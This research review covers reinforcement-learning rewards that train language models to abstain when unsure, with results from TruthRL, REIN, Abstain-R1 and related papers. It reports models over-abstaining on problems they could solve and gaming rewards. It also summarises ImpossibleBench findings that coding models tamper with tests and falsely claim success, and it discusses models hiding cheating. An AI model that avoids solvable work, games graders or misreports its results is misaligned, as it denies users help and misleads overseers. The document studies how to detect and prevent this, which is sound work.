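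The team also gave abstentions half a point and kept the other rewards the same, which raised the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. On CRAG, the benchmark used for training, Llama's abstention rate rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but about 63% of the additional answers Llama withheld would have been right, which is below the new threshold. The team had trained the model under a stricter rule than the one they used to evaluate it.

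R-Tuning, which the team used as a baseline, gave a worse result. It uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a penalty. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, taught the model to reply "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside the training data, Llama then abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the ternary reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

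R-Tuning appears to have made the model refuse problems it could solve, but the training may instead have stopped it from working through problems at all, in which case abstaining was often better than answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on factual answers, without any "I don't know" examples, also reduced accuracy on the maths problems, to 16.3%. A test that required both fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning could help separate these explanations.

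Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided a collapse partly because retrieved documents let the model answer enough questions correctly that answering scored better on average than abstaining. TruthRL's penalty of 1 also meant that dividing by the spread of rewards didn't change the intended threshold. The retrieval explanation may be incomplete, because without documents, Qwen initially gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG but still answered about a third of the questions after training.

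### Reinforced hesitation at higher penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested a wider range of penalties with a method called *reinforced hesitation*. The method also gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, but the researchers trained a separate model for each error penalty.

In the logic puzzles, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model has to work out which are which. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Trained with a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. It had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones, although the prompt didn't label them.

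With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Sampling may help explain the recovery. At 97% abstention, about one in five groups of eight responses still contains an answer, so the model can still learn from correct answers to abstain less. At 99.99%, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain one.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 didn't recover. According to the main text, it abstained on everything, though an appendix describes only a reduction in the number of answers. If it did abstain on everything, the penalty itself doesn't explain why. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 points per puzzle when the researchers graded it with a penalty of 20, while abstaining every time would have scored 0. The same starting model could therefore have learned a better policy, but it didn't when trained with the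 higher penalty.

Universal abstention can also be reasonable. When the team trained the same small model on medical exam questions, a penalty of 10 made it abstain on 99.6% of them. The threshold for answering at that penalty is 91% accuracy, and none of the medical models reached it, even on the questions they chose to answer. The most accurate model, trained with a penalty of 5, answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right.

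The trade-off was more gradual in competition maths. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty solved the problems that each Qwen3.5-4B model usually abstained on.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Threshold | No-penalty model's accuracy on the abstained problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50% | 34% |
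| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 67% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 91% | 75% |

At every penalty, the model's accuracy on the problems it skipped was below the threshold, so abstaining was justified on average. It can still be unhelpful to a student who can check solutions herself, because at a penalty of 10 she would lose many correct ones. The average can also hide individual problems that the model should have answered.

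The maths and medical models had a short warm-up with no penalty for wrong answers before the penalties began. In the medical runs, this raised accuracy from 32.9% to 48.0%, mostly by teaching the model to finish within the token limit. The warm-up may have helped the models avoid the early collapse described above, but the researchers didn't compare it with training that used penalties from the start.

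### Long answers that replace hard facts with easy ones

A model writing a long answer can leave out the claims it doubts or write about something easier instead. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) found both problems when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to write more accurate long answers. An automatic system checked each claim against web searches.

In an early experiment, the model had to say who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration lawyer, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A grader that only checks whether claims are correct would give this answer a high score, even though it left the question about Wildes mostly unanswered.

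The next table shows the results of training with different rewards, averaged over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
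| Precision and comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone made answers more accurate, but the judge rated them less helpful. Also rewarding the number of supported claims lowered helpfulness further, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding answers that another model rated better than the original model's largely solved the problem.

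Chen and colleagues also report that optimizing for factuality alone led to much shorter, less detailed answers, but the number of supported claims in the table rose under every reward. This is possibly because their formula divides supported claims by total claims plus one, so an answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of 50 true claims scores 0.98. A separate version, trained to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers, did lose detail. It averaged 17.5 supported claims, about a quarter fewer than the original model.

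The evidence for less relevant answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for shorter ones. It still depends on a model judge, and the team had no human ratings. It also doesn't show that the model could have given more information about Wildes than it did. A model with little information about a person might write about immigration law because it has nothing more relevant to include.

### Whether models avoid work or misjudge themselves

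A model that abstains on a solvable question may simply underestimate its chance of solving it. To show that the model is avoiding work, an experiment would have to establish both that it could solve the question and that it abstains less when solving takes less work. There is good evidence for the first, at least in small models, but only weak evidence for the second.

The logic puzzles in *Honesty over Accuracy* come closest to testing whether a model abstains on questions it could answer with more work. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 times in total, and accepted its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. Nearly four in five of the added answers were right, well above the 50% threshold. The model had abstained on many puzzles that it could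 solve with more attempts.

Some individual puzzles show the same pattern. The model trained without a penalty solved one of them 84.4% of the time, but the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on it in 53.1% of attempts. In another case, a model trained with a penalty of 10 followed nearly the same reasoning as a successful solution, then gave up one step before the end, citing the time it had spent.

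The researchers examined 44 abstentions and found that in 59% of them the model gave reasons of this kind, such as a problem taking too long. But the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. The model may have been following that instruction, or responding to the penalty for running out of tokens. Its stated reasons may also not be what caused it to stop.

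Misjudgement could explain the same behaviour. A model that reaches several contradictions may conclude that a puzzle is too hard when it is close to the solution. The researchers found that abstentions on solvable puzzles were worded much like those that avoided errors, which suggests that the model often couldn't tell the two cases apart.

None of these experiments varied the pressure to use fewer tokens while keeping the error penalty fixed. Researchers could train copies of one model with the same error penalty but different token limits or length penalties, then require each copy to attempt the questions on which it had abstained. If the copies under more pressure abstained more but solved just as many questions when required to try, that would be good evidence that they were avoiding work.

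There is less evidence of evasion in large commercial models, and many of their known failures involve answering when they should abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,273 medical questions and found no abstentions, even when the stated penalty for an error was 100 points. GPT-5-mini does abstain often, but most of its abstentions on SimpleQA were probably justified. When abstaining earned nothing, it answered more questions, and only about 9% of the extra answers were right. SimpleQA tests recall without web search, though, so the result doesn't show how often such a model gives up on a problem it could have solved with more work.

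## Rewards that favour worked-out, committed answers

A model should solve a question if it can do so with some effort, and abstain if it can't. A fixed error penalty doesn't distinguish these cases, because a quick "I don't know" avoids the penalty in both. Researchers have tried several rewards that do distinguish them, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but a model can still exploit each one.

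### Crediting abstention only when the model's own attempts fail

GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so a grader can use them to estimate whether the model can answer it. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16. If at least one was right, each right answer earned 1 point and each abstention lost 1. If none was right, each abstention earned 1 point. Before its final answer, the model also had to judge whether its draft answer was reliable, and it gained a point if it judged correctly and lost one if it didn't.

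The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems, a set of yes-or-no questions, and a multiple-choice science test. The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

| Test | Reflection without abstaining: right / wrong | Ternary reward: right / wrong | REIN: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2% / 14.8% | 80.6% / 12.1% | 85.0% / 8.8% |
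| MATH | 51.2% / 48.8% | 48.7% / 36.3% | 50.9% / 32.6% |
| StrategyQA | 70.3% / 29.7% | 62.7% / 29.9% | 69.2% / 21.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.1% / 17.9% | 77.5% / 15.1% | 80.9% / 12.6% |

REIN gave almost as many right answers as the version that never abstained, and far fewer wrong ones. It also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the ternary reward in all four tests. However, REIN's reward has two new parts, so this comparison can't show how much the rule for abstentions contributed.

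That rule sets a low bar for answering. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time, and abstentions then lose a point. This part of the reward therefore encourages answers that are wrong nine times in ten. That may be acceptable when training on maths problems, where more practice could raise the success rate, but it would be a bad policy for drug doses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed at random would almost always get at least one of 16 right, so abstaining would hardly ever earn credit.

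A model can also make a question look impossible by abstaining. If it gets half its attempts right but abstains 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of 16 responses will contain a right answer. In the other 92%, its abstentions earn a point. To avoid this, a grader could estimate the success rate from separate attempts in which the model isn't allowed to abstain.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sliding scale to reward abstention. If s is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right, abstaining earns 1 − 2s, which is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the expected score for answering is 2s − 1, and answering still scores better than abstaining only when s is above 50%. But the difference between the two scores is double that under the ternary reward. On a question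 that the model gets right 95% of the time, abstaining now scores 1.8 points less than answering, up from 0.9, so more effort is worthwhile.

In practice the gains were small. When Pan and colleagues put the new value straight into the reward, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, because a higher value for abstentions raised the group average and made right answers stand out less. They then applied it as a correction after GRPO had compared the responses. The model trained with this correction beat the one trained with the ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is close to chance, and average accuracy was almost unchanged. A correction at 30% strength did much worse than no correction or one at 50%, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large, and the team trained each version only once.

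Wei and colleagues tried a similar idea in TruthRL, giving abstentions a full point on questions that the model appeared not to know. This generally worked no better than their plain ternary reward. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) bases its reward on how closely the model's sampled responses agree in meaning. Agreement is a useful sign of confidence, but the responses can also agree when they are all wrong.

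### Rewarding correctness first and adding penalties later

An error penalty can make a weak model collapse into abstention. In the setting that Che and colleagues analyse, this happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, so a developer could prevent it by keeping the penalty L below a/(1 − a), where a is the model's current accuracy on its training questions. This limit is 0.25 at 20% accuracy, 1 at 50% and 3 at 75%, so the developer can raise the penalty as the model improves.

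Most of the evidence for this approach is indirect, such as the penalty-free warm-up in *Honesty over Accuracy*. No experiment described here compares a rising penalty with a fixed one.

Starting with a small penalty also fails if the training algorithm removes the difference between small and large penalties. GRPO does this in any group without a right answer, because it divides by the spread of rewards. *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains models to search for evidence, reports that abstention on answerable questions rose as a result to between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps, even though the penalty was 0.1, at which a model should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread preserved the effect of the penalty.

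A training stage that rewards only correct answers can also leave the model with a habit of guessing that is hard to remove. If the model abstains once in 1,000 responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain an abstention, so training rarely has one to reward. Including some unanswerable questions from the start would keep abstentions common enough for the model to learn from them.

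### Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that adding unanswerable problems to the training data taught most of the models to abstain, but also reduced accuracy on some answerable problems. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried to limit this loss of accuracy by penalizing abstentions on answerable questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned up to 1 point, depending on the model's explanation. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0.

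| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The penalty for needless abstention raised accuracy by 11 points, and the model still abstained on most unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues say the final model preserved its performance on answerable questions, since it started at 48.8%. But the last row suggests that the same model could have reached 67.5% without also learning to abstain. If its other answers were the same, about half of the additional answers it withheld would have been right.

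This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. If the model knows that a question has an answer, such as someone's date of birth, a wrong guess loses no points and an abstention loses one. Even a model with no idea of the answer and a perfect explanation for abstaining should abstain only if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

A model can also learn to recognize how the training questions were made unanswerable instead of checking whether a question can be solved. There is some reason for concern about this, because abstention rose by 59 points on Liang and colleagues' own test, which draws on the same sources as their supervised training data, but only by 10 and 9 points on two benchmarks from other teams. The 9-point gain was small partly because the abstention rate started at 82%. The untrained model already had much of the ability.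 With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, it abstained on 59% of the unanswerable questions instead of 9%.

Unanswerable questions can also lead a model to reason at length until it invents the missing fact. The reward in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) encourages the model to stop early on such questions. Its length term is zero for right answers and justified abstentions, so a model can't gain points by shortening a solution that already works, as it could under an ordinary length penalty.

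### Training one model across many stated thresholds

A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of caution. To train a model for every level, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a random threshold t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model learned to abstain more, but it barely adjusted to the threshold and abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers had more success when the model stated its confidence and a program then applied the threshold, an approach that Che and colleagues also recommend.

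*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to two problems. Dividing by the spread, as GRPO does, removed most of the difference between thresholds, because few groups contained a right answer, a wrong one and an abstention together. Without the division, the largest penalties dominated training and made it unstable. The researchers therefore dropped the division and multiplied all rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, raising b gradually from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged.

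| Stated threshold (t) | Start of training: right / wrong | End of training: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

This schedule starts with strong penalties and weakens them, the opposite of rewarding correctness first. It worked here, perhaps because the training mixture included many low thresholds, which kept answering worthwhile. With b fixed at 1, the model didn't learn to distinguish the thresholds. With b fixed at 0, it learned quickly, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

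When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its attempted answers rose from 68% to 81%. Skipping at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so the model was skipping more of the questions it was likely to get wrong. Its accuracy was still below the 90% target, however. On competition maths, He and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 and found that wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose.

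The model's main weakness was factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, the accuracy of its attempted answers fell short of the stated threshold by 38 percentage points on average. A model that ignored the threshold and got 5% of questions right would have fallen short by about 41 points. The tested model abstained more than one trained on correctness alone, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

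The shrinking rewards could also discourage long solutions. By the end of training, a right answer at a threshold of 0.9 earns only 0.1 points. If a developer also deducted 0.1 points for a long solution, a correct one would earn nothing. Any length penalty would have to shrink by the same factor as the reward.

### Requiring an abstention to explain what is missing

A model can say "I don't know" without having thought about the question, so grading its explanation makes abstaining less of a shortcut. *Abstain-R1* gave 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if the model correctly identified what prevented an answer. For example, one question defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that says y is undefined earns the full point, while one that objects to the definition of x earns 0.3. During training, a second language model compared each explanation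 with a reference.

The final model abstained and gave a correct explanation on 55% of unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% before training and 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. The 0.7 points account for only part of this improvement, since a version trained without them still reached 50%. The supervised stage, in which the model imitated written explanations, mattered more. Without it, the model abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly, apparently because it produced too few good explanations by chance for the reward to reinforce.

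A model could exploit this reward with a stock explanation such as "the question lacks information", if the judge accepted it. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training to make this harder. Their results still depend on model judges, and a judge that requires a match with the reference explanation may reject other valid ones.

The method also needs a known reason why the question has no answer. Researchers have one when they remove a condition from a maths problem, but not when a model cannot recall a birthday. The reward does not check what the model tried, either. If the model has tools, a grader could check a claim such as "I searched and found nothing" against the record of its searches and calculations.

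### The penalty that most encourages work

All these designs leave open how large the penalty should be if the aim is to motivate work. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) offers some theoretical guidance from forecasting. Li, Hartline and colleagues studied a forecaster who can work to improve an initial belief, and looked for the proper scoring rule that maximizes the expected gain in score from that work when scores are limited to a fixed range. Without the limit, a designer could increase the gain indefinitely by multiplying every score by a larger number.

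For a single yes-or-no event, a graph of the forecaster's expected score against her belief under the best rule is two straight lines that meet at the belief she held before working. Work moves her belief up or down, but the average of her possible new beliefs equals the old one. Along a straight line, the gains and losses cancel, so work doesn't raise her expected score. Work raises it only if her belief can cross the bend, and she is most likely to cross a bend placed at her starting belief.

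An error penalty creates the same shape. Below the threshold, the model abstains and its expected score is flat at 0, while above it the expected score rises. The bend is at t = L/(1 + L). To put it at p₀, the model's chance of being right before it works, the penalty should be

L = p₀/(1 − p₀).

Suppose a model has an answer with a 30% chance of being right and can check it. One time in three, the check raises the model's confidence to 90%. Otherwise, the check shows that the answer is wrong.

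| Error penalty (L) | Expected score without checking | Expected score with checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking raises the expected score most when the penalty L is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Under binary grading it adds nothing, because the model would submit the answer whatever the check found. At a penalty of 9, answering isn't expected to gain points even at 90% confidence.

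A developer could choose the penalty L for a set of questions by measuring how often the model is right when it answers immediately. L would be 0.25 for a set with 20% immediate accuracy, 1 for 50% and 4 for 80%. It would rise as the model improved, much as it does when correctness comes first. If working through the questions raises accuracy above the immediate rate, answering every question after working gains points on average, so one of the conditions for collapse is absent.

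The analogy is loose, partly because work in Li and colleagues' model reveals more about an event that the forecaster can't change, whereas a language model's work can produce a better answer. The formula still holds in the earlier example, where work raised the chance of being right from 10% to 95%. The gain from work is largest at L = 0.11, but at 0.94 it is only slightly larger than the 0.85 under binary grading. The choice of penalty therefore matters more for work that checks an answer than for work that finds one.

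The theory also treats effort as a single yes-or-no choice, although a model can stop reasoning at any point. It assumes, too, that the grader knows the starting belief. A set with an average quick accuracy of 50% might contain some questions that the model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, and a penalty of 1 would suit neither kind well. Li and colleagues prove that when the designer doesn't know the starting belief, the quadratic rule, which underlies the Brier score, has a worst case within a factor of 32 of the best possible. This guarantee is weak, but it gives some support for the Brier-based rewards described earlier.

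*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends the theory to several tasks. Some of its rules add up the scores for all the tasks and cap the total. The training methods described here score each response separately, so they would have to grade questions in batches to use such a rule.

The penalty that best gets a model to work out its answers may also be wrong for the people who use them. A penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer lets a model answer at 21% confidence, which would be dangerous in a pharmacy. A developer could use a low penalty while the model learns to solve problems, then train it to follow stricter confidence thresholds.

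### Finding evasion by requiring an answer

A tester can check for over-abstention by requiring the model to answer the questions it skipped. Suppose L is 1, so the threshold is 50%, and a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions. When the model has to answer those 40, it gets 24 right, or 60%. The model is over-abstaining, and answering them would have added 24 − 16 = 8 points to its score. However, a model with a true success rate of 50% would get at least 24 of 40 right about 13% of the time, so a reliable test needs several hundred abstentions.

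The opposite check uses the 60 questions the model chose to answer. If the model got 27 of them right, or 45%, it was also answering when it should have abstained. A model can fail both checks if it skips the wrong questions.

Wu et al. require a behaviourally calibrated model to pass both checks at every threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, models trained with two of their methods nearly did so. The frontier models they tested answered too often at high thresholds and abstained too often at low ones. He et al. used forced answers for a different purpose, to test whether training had damaged the model's ability. When they set the threshold to 0 for every question, their 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for one trained on correctness alone.

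A model forced to answer may reason more or less than it did before abstaining, so the tester should vary how much reasoning the model can do. The table uses invented results for the same 40 questions.

| Condition for the forced answer | Right out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no reasoning | 8 (20%) |
| Usual token limit | 24 (60%) |
| Four times the usual limit | 32 (80%) |

The model could have reached the threshold within the usual token limit, so its abstentions look evasive, or at least premature. They would have been sensible for a model that wasn't going to work on the answers. The third row doesn't make them worse, because whoever pays for the extra tokens may prefer an abstention. The tester should also let the model abstain under the larger limit. If forced accuracy rises but the abstention rate doesn't fall, the model isn't using the extra tokens to decide when to answer.

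This works well as a test but is risky as a training reward. If an abstention loses points whenever the forced answer is right, the model can avoid the penalty by getting the forced answer wrong. A developer could prevent this by taking the forced answers from a separate copy of the model that is rewarded only for being right.

### Claims of success in long tasks

In a long task such as repairing a program, the model usually ends with a message about the result. Claiming success without checking is like guessing, saying "This should fix it" is hedging, and reporting failure is like abstaining. Reporting failure is evasive if the model could have finished the job.

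Automatic tests often grade the program and ignore the message, so an honest report of failure earns no more than a false claim of success. Suppose a true claim of success earns 1 point, a false one loses L points and a report of failure earns 0. A model whose repair has a 60% chance of working can claim success immediately, or run a reliable test first and report the result. If L is 0, both choices average 0.6 points, so testing doesn't improve the score. If L is 1, claiming immediately averages 0.2 and testing first still averages 0.6. This example closely matches Li and colleagues' theory, because the test reveals whether the repair works without changing it.

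A coding model may also be able to tamper with the tests or write code that passes them without solving the task, options that a factual quiz doesn't offer. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this by altering coding tasks so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The frontier models of the time cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

A developer can let the model declare a task impossible, an option *ImpossibleBench* also explores. During training, this option helps only if using it earns some reward. If only passing the tests counts, declaring a task impossible scores 0 and cheating scores 1. But if the option always earns full credit, a model can use it to avoid difficult tasks. The developer would need to mix possible and impossible tasks, rewarding the option on the impossible ones and penalizing it on the others, as *Abstain-R1* does with questions. A tester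 can then remove the option and ask the model to continue. If the model finishes many of the tasks it had declared impossible, it was giving up too soon.

OpenAI's work on confessions (2025) rewards honesty separately from success on the task. After its main response, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards this report only for honesty. If admitting to cheating lost the model the point it had earned by cheating, it would score higher by hiding it. With separate rewards, admitting it earns the honesty reward without lowering the task reward.

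A confession doesn't remove the reward for cheating, but a developer can use it to decide which results to discard and which tests to repair. It can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't detected, and the grader needs some way to verify the confession. The honesty reward must also not influence how the model does the task. REIN adds its reward for judging the draft to its reward for the final answer, so a model could learn to write a wrong draft, correctly judge it wrong, and then fix it to earn both rewards.

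Long tasks also produce a record of the work, which a grader can reward directly. *EchoSpec* adds a bonus if a search model retrieves the document containing the key evidence, and up to half as much for intermediate documents. The model gets this bonus whether it then answers or abstains, so the bonus encourages searching without changing the confidence threshold for answering. This requires knowing in advance which documents matter, which is possible with prepared training questions but not with most real ones. The model could also collect the bonus by retrieving as many documents as possible, so the developer would need to limit the number of searches or penalise each one.
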